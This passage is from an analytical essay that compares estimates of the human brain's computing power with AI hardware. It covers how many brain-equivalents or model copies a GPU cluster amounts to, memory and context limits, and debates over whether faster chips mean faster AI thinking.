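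Byrnes uses programs that run old video games to show how much computing power imitation can take. A 2011 program that tried to reproduce the Super Nintendo console exactly struggled to keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, although the console itself ran at about 3 megahertz. Less exact programs had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

A critic in the comments below the essay accepts the figure of 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic events per second but says that a GPU would need about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s to process them. GPUs reach their rated speed only on full tables of numbers, while each neuron connects to very few of the others. A table of the brain's connections would be mostly zeros, and the GPU would waste most of its operations on them. The critic also expects memory bandwidth to be a bottleneck. Reading one byte per event takes 10<sup>14</sup> bytes per second, which is about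 100 times what an RTX 4090 can deliver and would require about 30 H100s.

Byrnes replies that a person's knowledge would fit in a much smaller space than the synapses suggest. He first estimated 10 gigabytes or less, then raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him that some people have memorised thousands of books. The critic answers that compact storage makes information slower to use. Neither can settle the matter without knowing what the software would look like. But the objection shows that a GPU rated at 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s does not necessarily perform 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, as the utilisation figures for training runs also show.

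Recent papers have not narrowed the range. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, adopts 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s as a rough yardstick, with a range of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. He says the low end counts only spikes at synapses, and that adding dendrites and slower chemical signals raises the figure. But the brain's energy use limits firing rates, so only 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes reach synapses per second, which puts his low end at the top of that count.

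*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) estimates the brain's computing power at 6.24 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. The estimate comes from a theory in which neurons work in spherical groups that store information in repeating patterns of spikes. Ma and Guo simulated small groups, some of only five or ten neurons, and extended the theory to the whole brain. To support it, they calculate that the brain would operate at 79% of the efficiency that Landauer's principle allows. If anything, this result counts against the theory, because Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and neurons use between 10<sup>5</sup> and 10<sup>8</sup> times the minimum energy physically required.

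### Brain-scale simulations on real machines

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 GPUs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations approaching human scale as feasibility studies with simplified biology.

Human-scale brain models are greatly simplified. Researchers have complete wiring maps of the brains of adult fruit flies but not of a human brain, so they have to fill in most of the connections in a human-scale model from general rules. Zanichelli and colleagues say that most models also leave out the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons. Researchers can't check such a model neuron by neuron, because no recording method has yet captured the individual spikes of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

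Such a run shows that a machine can hold and update a network of that size, but not that the network can do what a person can, so it cannot confirm or refute the estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, who simulated large networks on an IBM supercomputer, estimated in 2009 that such a simulation would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s to run as fast as a living brain. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a human-scale model, estimated that matching the brain's speed would take a million processors at 384 gigahertz each, or 3.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> clock cycles per second in total. Both figures are above the mechanistic range, as expected for programs that copy neurons in some detail.

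According to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulations of mammal brains are now limited mostly by memory and by the connections between chips, more than by arithmetic. Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all the synapses in his simulation. He did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the whole network at every time step. The example cluster of 100,000 H100s has 8,000 terabytes of main memory, which would still be too little. Even at one byte per synapse, 10<sup>14</sup> synapses would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s, although a single H100 has a peak rate of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.

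### Enough hardware without the software

The estimates in this range all assume that the right program is available, and they don't show how to write it. When Carlsmith published his report in 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could already perform about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, 400 times his central figure, but nobody had a program that would let it do everything a person can do.

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that computing power may help little if we don't know enough about how a brain works. The worm has 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. An ordinary computer has far more FLOP/s than it needs to simulate so few neurons. Yet Carlsmith found no simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer models reproduce specific behaviours, though these models still fall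 well short of simulating the whole animal.

Better measurements might not be enough either. In 2017, Jonas and Kording tested standard neuroscience methods on a simulated 6502, a simple 1970s microprocessor. They could observe and change every part of it, and engineers already knew exactly how it worked. The methods revealed patterns in the data but not how the chip processes information.

AI developers avoid this problem by training a network instead of working out its program by hand, but training takes much more computing than running the trained network. An image-recognition network called ResNet-152 uses about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to train, a billion times as much. A computer that could run a human-level system might therefore be far too small to train one.

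A large amount of training compute does not guarantee human-level ability either. If a brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, it would perform about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in the first 20 years of life. Meta used about 60 times as much to train Llama 3.1 405B, and the model still lacked many of the abilities of a 20-year-old. What a network learns also depends on its design, its data and how its developers train it, which a figure in FLOP/s does not describe.

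## How many brains or running models a cluster equals

The example cluster of 100,000 H100s peaks at 9.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s per brain, that equals the arithmetic of about 100,000 brains. Comparing transistors, memory or electricity instead gives different ratios, and the table lists the common ones.

| Comparison | Cluster | Brain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
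| Transistors to neurons | 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 8.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> | about 93,000 |
| Transistors to synapses | 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> | 8 to 80 |
| Possible switchings to spikes, per second | 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | about 8.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> | about 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| FLOP/s, high brain estimate | 9.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> | about 1,000 |
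| FLOP/s, middle brain estimate | 9.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | about 100,000 |
| FLOP/s, low brain estimate | 9.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> | about 10 million |
| Bytes of main memory to synapses, at one byte each | 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> | 8 to 80 |
| Chip power to brain power | 70 megawatts | 20 watts | 3.5 million |

The FLOP/s rows give the cluster's size in brain-equivalents, which is its FLOP/s divided by an estimate of the FLOP/s that would be enough to match a brain. Sharma uses the same unit but doesn't claim that hardware with that much compute reproduces a mind. The table uses peak rates, which give 100,000 brain-equivalents at the middle estimate. A job that reaches 40% of the peak has about 40,000.

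### Why the ratios are thirteen orders of magnitude apart

The largest ratio in the table is about 20 trillion times the smallest, although both describe the same hardware. Two changes of unit explain the whole gap. Dividing the number of transistors by 10<sup>15</sup> synapses gives 8. Dividing by 86 billion neurons instead, a number about 11,600 times smaller, gives 93,000. Multiplying the transistors by 1.8 billion clock cycles a second, and the neurons by one spike a second, then raises the ratio to 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup>.

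Both changes favour the machine. A neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses, while a transistor is a single switch. The switching ratio also compares a maximum with an average, because it assumes that every transistor switches in every cycle but counts only the spikes that neurons fire. If 10% of the transistors switch in each cycle, the ratio falls to about 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>, though it still compares two different kinds of event.

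The FLOP/s ratios also vary, by a factor of 10,000, but in their case because nobody knows how much arithmetic would match a brain. Each one does compare quantities in the same unit, dividing the cluster's FLOP/s by an estimate of the FLOP/s that the brain's tasks require. They are therefore the only ratios in the table that are relevant to what a cluster could do with the right software.

At one byte per synapse, the cluster's memory has room for 8 to 80 complete sets of synapses. One byte is generous, since Bartol and colleagues measured 4.7 bits per synapse, though Sharma also uses 10<sup>15</sup> bytes for a whole brain. The cluster could not hold 100,000 different brains, each with its own knowledge, even if it could do enough arithmetic to run them. It could run 100,000 copies of one brain-sized program only if the copies shared most of what they stored, as copies of a language model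 do.

The chips use 3.5 million times as much electricity as a brain but supply perhaps 100,000 brain-equivalents, so each brain-equivalent uses 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain. At 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s per brain, it would use 3,500 times as much, and at 10<sup>13</sup> the chips would be nearly three times as efficient as the brain. Sharma assumes that real AI workloads perform about 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule, somewhat less than an H100's peak. With his range for the brain, that makes the brain 50 to 5,000 times as efficient as the AI hardware.

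### Two ratios that agree by accident

The transistor-to-neuron ratio is 93,000 and the middle FLOP/s ratio is about 99,000. The two are close by coincidence, so neither confirms the other. An H100 has nearly as many transistors as a brain has neurons, and its peak 16-bit speed is close to the middle estimate for a brain, so both ratios come out near the number of chips.

Changing one of the inputs can make the two ratios differ. With 8-bit numbers, the FLOP/s ratio doubles to 200,000. Including the transistors in main memory raises the transistor ratio to about 840,000. With Sharma's central value of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s for a brain, the FLOP/s ratio falls to 10,000. For 100,000 A100s, the transistor ratio would be 63,000 and the FLOP/s ratio 31,000. For 100,000 B200s, the two ratios would still agree, at about 240,000 and 250,000, but only because the B200 has about as many FLOP/s per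 transistor as the H100.

### Counting running models instead

We can avoid the uncertainty about the brain by asking how many copies of a model the cluster could run. A model needs about two FLOP per active parameter to process a token, so:

tokens per second = utilisation × FLOP/s / (2 × active parameters)

For a model with 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters at 10% utilisation, this gives:

0.10 × 9.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> / (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) = about 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> tokens per second

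If each copy writes 10 tokens a second, or about 7.5 words, the cluster runs 5 million copies, 50 for each chip.

The inputs are guesses, though plausible for a large current model. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, and assumes chips running models reach 5% to 30% utilisation. Across both ranges, the example cluster could run between 800,000 and 30 million copies.

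Each copy in the example does 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s of useful arithmetic, 500 times less than the middle estimate for a brain. That is why the cluster can run 5 million copies but has only 100,000 brain-equivalents. Either the model does less than a brain, or it does some of the same work with less arithmetic, but we can't tell which from the counts alone.

The rate of 10 tokens a second is also an assumption. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, used it as a generous allowance for everything a person writes, says and thinks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, assumed 100 tokens a minute for a person's inner monologue. *Counting AGIs*, an essay written for a course on AI safety, also gives average speeds for typing and reading, and Epoch AI uses an estimate of the speed of thought. The table divides the cluster's 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> tokens per second by each of these rates.

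| Speed that counts as one person | Tokens per second | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, 52 words a minute | 1.2 | 43 million |
| Inner monologue, 100 tokens a minute | 1.7 | 30 million |
| Reading, 238 words a minute | 5.3 | 9 million |
| Thinking, 380 words a minute | 8.4 | 6 million |
| Davidson's allowance | 10 | 5 million |

### How long contexts lower the count

The formula covers only arithmetic, but a running copy also needs memory. For every token in its context (the text it has read and written so far), a model stores intermediate results in the KV cache. It has to read the whole cache again for each new token.

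The size of the cache depends on the model. Kimi K2.6, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot, compresses its cache heavily. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts its cache at about 280 megabytes for a context of 8,000 tokens, or 35 kilobytes per token.

Suppose the example model has a cache of the same size. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of main memory, and the model's 10<sup>11</sup> parameters take up 100 gigabytes at 8 bits each, which leaves 540 gigabytes for caches. If the cluster runs 5 million copies, each of its 12,500 servers must hold 400 of them, so each copy gets 1.35 gigabytes, enough for about 39,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, a copy needs about 4.5 gigabytes, and a server has room for only 120 copies. The cluster's total then falls from 5 million to 1.5 million, although its FLOP/s haven't changed.

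Long contexts also slow the chips down. Reading the cache uses memory bandwidth, and processing the user's text uses computation that produces no output. Epoch AI modelled these effects together for all the NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. These 3.4 million GPUs made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI adjusted its model to match 111 real test runs, then estimated how much text the chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6.

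| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output tokens per second | Copies at 10 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 600 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 50 million |

The same chips produce 40 times as much output with short requests as with long ones. In the calculation before the adjustment, a GB200 rack of 72 GPUs reached its maximum output with about 870 simultaneous requests of 8,000 tokens each, but only 130 of 25,000 tokens each. The copies in the last column measure output, not the number of conversations. Epoch AI assumes that users want at least 35 tokens a second, so the chips could serve at most about 570 million short requests at a time.

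FLOP/s are therefore a poor guide to how many copies different chips can run. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

### What published counts assume

Epoch AI's count of digital workers is the closest to the calculation above. Epoch estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models in 2025, 44% of its total, and that GPT-5 could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day on them. It also made an estimate from usage. About 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, at an assumed 4,000 tokens each, come to 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for software that calls the model directly brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

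Scaled to 100,000 chips, 19 trillion tokens a day is about 46 million tokens a second, close to the example's 50 million. This agreement gives the formula some support, because half of the evidence comes from usage instead of hardware. But the length of a message is a guess, and the hardware half uses much the same assumptions as the example.

Counts for future systems vary far more, because nobody knows how large the models will be. *Counting AGIs* estimates how many copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) its developer could run on the hardware that trained it. An AGI here is a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can. The essay starts from Davidson's estimate for GPT-4. He assumed a training run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP over 115 days, which implies hardware that delivers 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. If each copy uses 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per token and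 produces 10 tokens a second, that hardware could run 300,000 copies.

The essay then tries several methods. One of its cases is a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by 2030, which over 100 days implies 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> useful FLOP/s. At 10 tokens a second per copy, its inputs give these results:

| Assumption about one AGI | Copies |
|---|---|
| FLOP per token rise in proportion to training compute, starting from GPT-3 | about 10,000 |
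| One AGI needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, like a brain | 23 million |
| The model is 100 times the size of GPT-4 and runs on 102 million H100-equivalents | 26 million |
| A token costs no more than it did with GPT-4 | 8.6 billion |

The highest count is more than 800,000 times the lowest. The essay considers its first assumption the least justified and concludes that the number will probably lie between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions. That range fairly reflects how little anyone knows, but it is too wide to plan with. *Taking AGI literally bananas* (2026), an essay on the economics of AGI, assumes 100 million human-equivalent systems, roughly one for each H100-equivalent its author expects to exist. This is equivalent to using the brain-equivalent method with a brain at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.

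In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about very rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) estimates the number of model copies mainly from chip memory. He projects that a leading company will use 6% of its chips to run AI researchers. In early 2027, that share would be 400,000 H100-equivalents, running 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second. By the end of the year, it would be a million H100-equivalents, running 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, although he gives the number of copies as about a million in his summary.

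Dean does not check whether the chips could do enough arithmetic for the first of these counts. His early-2027 model has the equivalent of 10 trillion active parameters, so each token takes about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP. The 300,000 copies would need 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, about 1.7 times the 8-bit peak of 400,000 H100-equivalents. The chips could run that many copies only if they used 4-bit arithmetic at nearly full utilisation, or if the model did much less arithmetic per token than its size suggests. For the end of 2027, Dean assumes a model one-fifth the size. Running the number of copies he gives for that date would take about half of the 8-bit peak, still far more than the 5% to 30% of peak that Epoch AI assumes.

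In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) counts digital minds, which he defines as AI systems that show enough of five traits: stable goals, a coherent personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. He projects hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a margin of error of several orders of magnitude. He expects demand for these systems to limit their number, because there will probably be enough chips to run them.

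Shiller's count also depends on what he treats as one mind. If a single model on one group of GPUs talks to a hundred people as a hundred different virtual friends, he counts a hundred minds, even though only one model is running. The 400 copies on a server in the example could also be counted as one model, because they share one set of parameters and differ only in their contexts.

### Why a copy is not a worker

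A copy that writes at the speed of human thought may still take longer than a person to finish a task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has timed people on software tasks and given the same tasks to models. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At 10 tokens a second, a copy writes 36,000 tokens an hour, so it would need about 3 to 28 hours to do the same task.

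The example cluster produces about 4.3 trillion tokens in 24 hours. At GPT-5's rate on these tasks, that would replace between 540,000 and 5.4 million eight-hour working days. This range already accounts for the copies working around the clock. Without that advantage, 5 million copies would do the work of 180,000 to 1.8 million people at any moment.

The rate depends on the task. GPT-5 translates a text using far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would take, so one copy could do the work of several translators. Epoch AI therefore combined the rate from METR's tasks with the speed of human thought, and estimated that OpenAI could deploy 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing the same computing power by 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s per brain gives only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller, but by its own figures it is about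 70 times smaller.

*Counting AGIs* tries to allow for such differences with a measure of capability per token. A model that needs 1,000 times as many tokens as a person has a capability of 0.001. The essay's formula should multiply by this figure, but it divides by it, which would make the less capable model 1,000 times more numerous.

Even a corrected count applies only to tasks that the model can finish. Epoch AI stresses that people can do many tasks that current AI systems can't do with any amount of computing power, so the 7 million AI workers in its estimate could not replace that many people. Running more copies does not add the missing abilities, because every copy has the same parameters.

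Extra copies can also lack other resources they need. In Dean's forecast, the company uses 6% of its chips to run AI researchers, because running more of them would leave too few chips for the experiments they propose. Those experiments use 35% of the chips by late 2027. Dean also expects each additional copy to contribute less than the one before.

### The world's chips and all of humanity

Eight billion people at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each come to 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s. The example cluster's 16-bit peak is about 1/80,000 of that. All the AI chips sold through 2025, about 20 million H100-equivalents, have a combined 8-bit peak of 4.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s, which is 0.5% of humanity's total, or 40 million brain-equivalents.

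The number of human brains that the world's AI chips equaled at the end of 2025 depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. The chips equaled 400,000 people at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s per brain, and 4 billion, half of humanity, at 10<sup>13</sup>.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of 3.4 a year. At that pace, it would match the combined computing power of all human brains during 2026 at the low estimate of the brain's computing power, in 2030 at the middle estimate, and in 2034 at the high one.

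Energy makes the later dates doubtful. At Sharma's 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule, the 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s needed to match humanity would take 8 trillion watts, about 40% of humanity's energy use. All data centres together used 0.24% in 2024. Eight billion brains run on 160 billion watts, less than 1%. Chips will become more efficient, but matching humanity by 2030 would need very large gains.

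AI chips seem to compare more favorably with people when output is measured in tokens. If each person counts as 10 tokens a second, humanity produces 80 billion a second. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's newest chips at the end of 2025 could produce a quarter of that with short requests and 0.6% of it with long ones.

No one developer controls all these chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a fifth of the total. A commenter on *Counting AGIs* argues that a company with an AGI could earn more from a chip than anyone else, outbid other customers and soon run copies of it on most of the world's chips. The reply from *Counting AGIs* is that long-term contracts would tie up some of the chips and that it is not obvious how fast a company could get more.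 Neither side gives figures for the delay, so the world's stock is best taken as an upper limit on the chips one company could use.

### What a cluster does during pre-training

All these counts of copies are for chips running a finished model. In pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from existing text, the example cluster would process about 66 million tokens a second for a model with 10<sup>11</sup> parameters, slightly more than the 50 million it could handle when running the finished model. The training figure assumes 40% utilisation and six FLOP per parameter for each token.

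The cluster is only using existing text to adjust the parameters of a single model. It isn't answering questions or carrying out tasks, so it isn't equivalent to the nearly 7 million readers at work that dividing 66 million by 10 would suggest.

While training Llama 3.1 405B, 16,384 H100s held only 128 copies of the model, all working on one job. At 10% utilisation, the same chips could later run about 200,000 copies, each generating 10 tokens a second on its own task.

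Some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning and generating training text, do involve running copies of the model. Dean forecasts that a leading company in 2026 will use 16% of its computing power for pre-training, 24% for later training such as reinforcement learning, 20% for generating data and 28% for serving customers. The rest will go to experiments, research assistants and monitoring. On these figures, counting all of a company's chips as running copies for users would give a number more than three times too high.

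## Does faster hardware mean faster thinking

Five million copies of a model, each writing 10 tokens a second, have the same throughput (total output per second) as a single copy writing 50 million tokens a second. But the single copy has 5 million times the serial speed, which is how fast one copy can take steps that each depend on the step before.

How much this matters depends on the job. Both set-ups can translate 5 million letters in an hour if each letter takes a slow copy an hour. But consider a proof with 1,000 steps, where each step builds on the one before and takes a slow copy an hour. The single fast copy finishes in under a second. The 5 million slow copies need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, because they can't start a step until the previous one is finished. They can try many approaches to each step at once, but that helps only if the time is spent finding the right approach.

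A cluster that equals 100,000 brains in FLOP/s therefore does not think 100,000 times as fast as a person. People who expect AI to think much faster than humans usually base this on clock rate instead.

### The claim of 10,000 times

The best-known version of the clock argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, they write, while an unusually fast neuron fires only a hundred times. They allow 1,000 transistor operations for the work of one spike. At a billion switchings a second, this gives:

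10<sup>9</sup> / 1,000 = 10<sup>6</sup> spikes' worth of work per second

10<sup>6</sup> / 100 = 10,000

One estimate is that modern hardware could run human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than a brain does. At that speed, a year of human thinking would take about 53 minutes.

The book's online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, uses the figure to illustrate what is physically possible, not as a forecast. It describes an imaginary machine in which hundreds of transistors store the state of each neuron and change 1,000 times in sequence for every spike. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this allowance very generous. It covers only transmitting a spike, not the neuron's "decision" to fire, but they would be surprised if that decision needed well over 1,000 sequential switches.

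The figure of a hundred spikes a second is also open to question. A brain's serial speed depends on how soon one neuron can affect the next, which is not the same as how often each one fires. A hardware engineer who commented on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* put the brain's pace at about 1,000 steps a second, which would lower the ratio from 10,000 to 1,000.

### What "transistor operations" means

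Readers of the book argued online about the phrase "1,000 transistor operations". One critic took it to mean all the transistor switching needed to do the work of one neuron spike. A neuron has about 1,000 synapses, so even at one FLOP per synapse, a spike takes 1,000 FLOP. An H100 switches transistors about 15,000 times per FLOP, or 15 million times per spike. On this reading, the book's figure of 1,000 is far too small.

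Others took the phrase to mean steps in series, or roughly clock cycles, and the supplement confirms that reading. Circuits can do most of the 15 million switchings in parallel, so only the longest chain of dependent steps matters. To add 1,000 inputs, for example, a chip can add them in pairs, then add the 500 results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds instead of 999 additions in series. If each addition takes eight clock cycles, the sum takes about 80 cycles, well within the allowance of 1,000.

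At least one critic in this exchange had expected AIs to run faster than people but considered the transistor argument invalid, then withdrew that objection after reading a defence of the argument. Another participant accepted the serial reading and granted that an AI on a large cluster might think far faster than any human, but doubted that it could outwit human society.

The arithmetic is defensible if it compares only the speed of serial steps, but the hardware then needs enough circuits to do everything else in parallel. An H100 has about 270,000 multiply-add units for 16-bit numbers. Giving each of a brain's 10<sup>14</sup> synapses its own unit would take about 370 million H100s, 18 times as many as all the AI chips sold through 2025. Purpose-built chips could pack the units more tightly, but nobody has built such a machine.

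### Why current models are slower

Yudkowsky used a version of the clock argument in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Ege Erdil, who also worked on the study of chip energy limits by Ho and colleagues, criticized the argument in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, published in January 2024, before the book came out. He argues that a clock cycle is far too short for a GPU to do anything useful, and he works out how long a useful step takes.

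An A100 with a clock of 1.41 gigahertz needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication, which is more than 6,000 cycles. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical language model has about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that have to wait for earlier results:

100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

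One copy can write about 50 tokens a second, no matter how many other copies the GPUs are running. Each token takes about 28 million clock cycles.

We can also use Erdil's figures to compare single steps. A neuron that spikes 100 times a second takes 10 milliseconds from one spike to the next, while an efficient multiplication on the A100 takes 100 microseconds. If one multiplication were equivalent to one round of spikes, the GPU would be 100 times as fast as the brain, or only 10 times as fast if the brain takes 1,000 steps a second. Nobody knows whether the two kinds of step are comparable, but the calculation does show that the clock argument underestimates the GPU's time per step, which is 100 microseconds rather than one.

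Erdil also argues that if a brain does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, and a language model needs 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per token, the brain has enough computing power to run the model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concludes that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. This goes too far, because spare computing power does not help a person finish a chain of reasoning sooner. One commenter pointed out that 50 tokens a second comes to about 18,000 lines of code an hour, far more than any programmer writes.

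Erdil answered that the quality of the code matters as well as the speed. By his estimate, a language model writes about 20 times as fast as a person types, while a computer multiplies 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times as fast as a person does. He argued that systems that can handle more varied and difficult tasks generally have slower serial speeds. He expected AI to outpace people in some ways, but because of greater throughput or better software rather than higher clock speeds.

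### What hardware permits

The main reply to Erdil is that he describes current models on current GPUs, while the clock argument is about what hardware permits. The engineer in the discussion below his essay proposed giving every parameter of a model its own multiply-add unit, so the chips would never have to fetch parameters from memory. The engineer calculated that a model with 175 billion parameters would need as much silicon as about 310,000 H100s. That calculation counted each multiply-add as one FLOP instead of two, so the corrected figure is about 650,000 H100s, or six and a half times the example cluster. The engineer expected the system to run about a million times as fast as a brain, but agreed that nobody would build it, because slower systems shared among many users earn more from the same silicon and power.

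Erdil objected that signals cannot travel faster than light. He estimated that a single chip with 10<sup>15</sup> multiply-add units would cover about two square kilometres, and that light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer would instead use thousands of small chips joined by optical links, with a group of neighbouring chips for each layer. The clock could then stay fast, but Erdil pointed out that signals would still take time to travel between the groups.

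Links between chips also make the 10,000-fold speedup hard to reach. That speed allows only one microsecond per spike, and a model of a whole brain would not fit on one chip. Signals take two microseconds to travel between the unusually large AI chips made by Cerebras, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. If every step had to cross such a link and then took one microsecond of computing, the machine would be about 3,300 times as fast as a neuron firing a hundred times a second. Better links would raise that figure. The example cluster already has enough arithmetic capacity to run a brain-sized program at 10,000 times human speed, since 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is a tenth of its 16-bit peak.

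Another commenter reasoned from power density that silicon could run the brain's computations many orders of magnitude faster, since engineers usually turn extra power into higher clock rates. A processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre. For a chip one millimetre thick, that is 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, compared with about 0.01 for a brain.

The gap in power density depends heavily on what we measure. A GB200 NVL72 rack uses 140 kilowatts and has a volume of roughly 1.4 cubic metres, so its power density is 0.1 watts per cubic centimetre. This is only about five times that of a brain running on 20 watts. The rack's volume includes cooling and wiring, but a brain's volume also includes blood vessels and long nerve fibres. Engineers can also use extra power to run more circuits instead of faster ones, as they do in GPUs. Power density therefore supports the view that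 brains are slow for the sake of efficiency, but it doesn't support any particular speed-up.

### Speeds in 2026

The most useful evidence on serial speed comes from special chips that now run large models. A GPU must reread a model's parameters from its memory stacks for every token. Cerebras (2026) describes a chip made from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory spread among 900,000 processor cores. The memory delivers 21 petabytes a second, so the chip can read all of it in about two microseconds, while an H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read all of its main memory. Larger models run on several wafers, each holding some of the layers.

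In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on these wafers at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times its standard speed. OpenAI's existing Fast mode reaches up to 2.5 times the standard speed. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) notes that both Ultrafast figures are maximums and that OpenAI has not published how often users reach them.

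The table adds speeds for other models. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 and the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark come from Edwards (2026), *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*. The speed for DeepSeek's model comes from *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, Kimi K2.6's from VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model*, and GPT-OSS-120B's from StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4*. The last column divides each speed by the 10 tokens a second that Davidson allows for one person.

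| Model and service | Hardware | Tokens per second for one user | Multiple of 10 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPUs | about 54, from the factor of 14 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | not stated | 68 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | not stated | 78 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | not stated | up to about 134 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | not stated | about 170 | 17 |
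| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Cerebras wafers | up to 750 | 75 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Cerebras wafers | almost 1,000 | 100 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Cerebras wafers | more than 1,000 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Cerebras CS-4 | more than 4,400, claimed | 440 |

Erdil's estimate of 50 tokens a second is still fairly accurate for the standard services, but the wafers show that chips can run faster. A model would have to produce 100,000 tokens a second to write 10,000 times as fast as Davidson's allowance, which is more than 20 times the highest speed in the table.

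The wafers also show that clock rate is a poor guide to speed across different designs. According to The Next Web, the wafers in Cerebras's older system run at about 1.4 gigahertz, almost the same clock rate as Erdil's A100. Yet these wafers run GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, or one token every 1.9 million cycles, compared with one every 28 million on the A100. Most of the gain presumably comes from keeping the parameters next to the arithmetic circuits.

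For a fixed design, clock speed matters a great deal. The newer CS-4 appears to use the same chip as its predecessor, running at about 2.8 gigahertz. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) reports that each wafer can give a user twice as many tokens a second as before, but uses more power.

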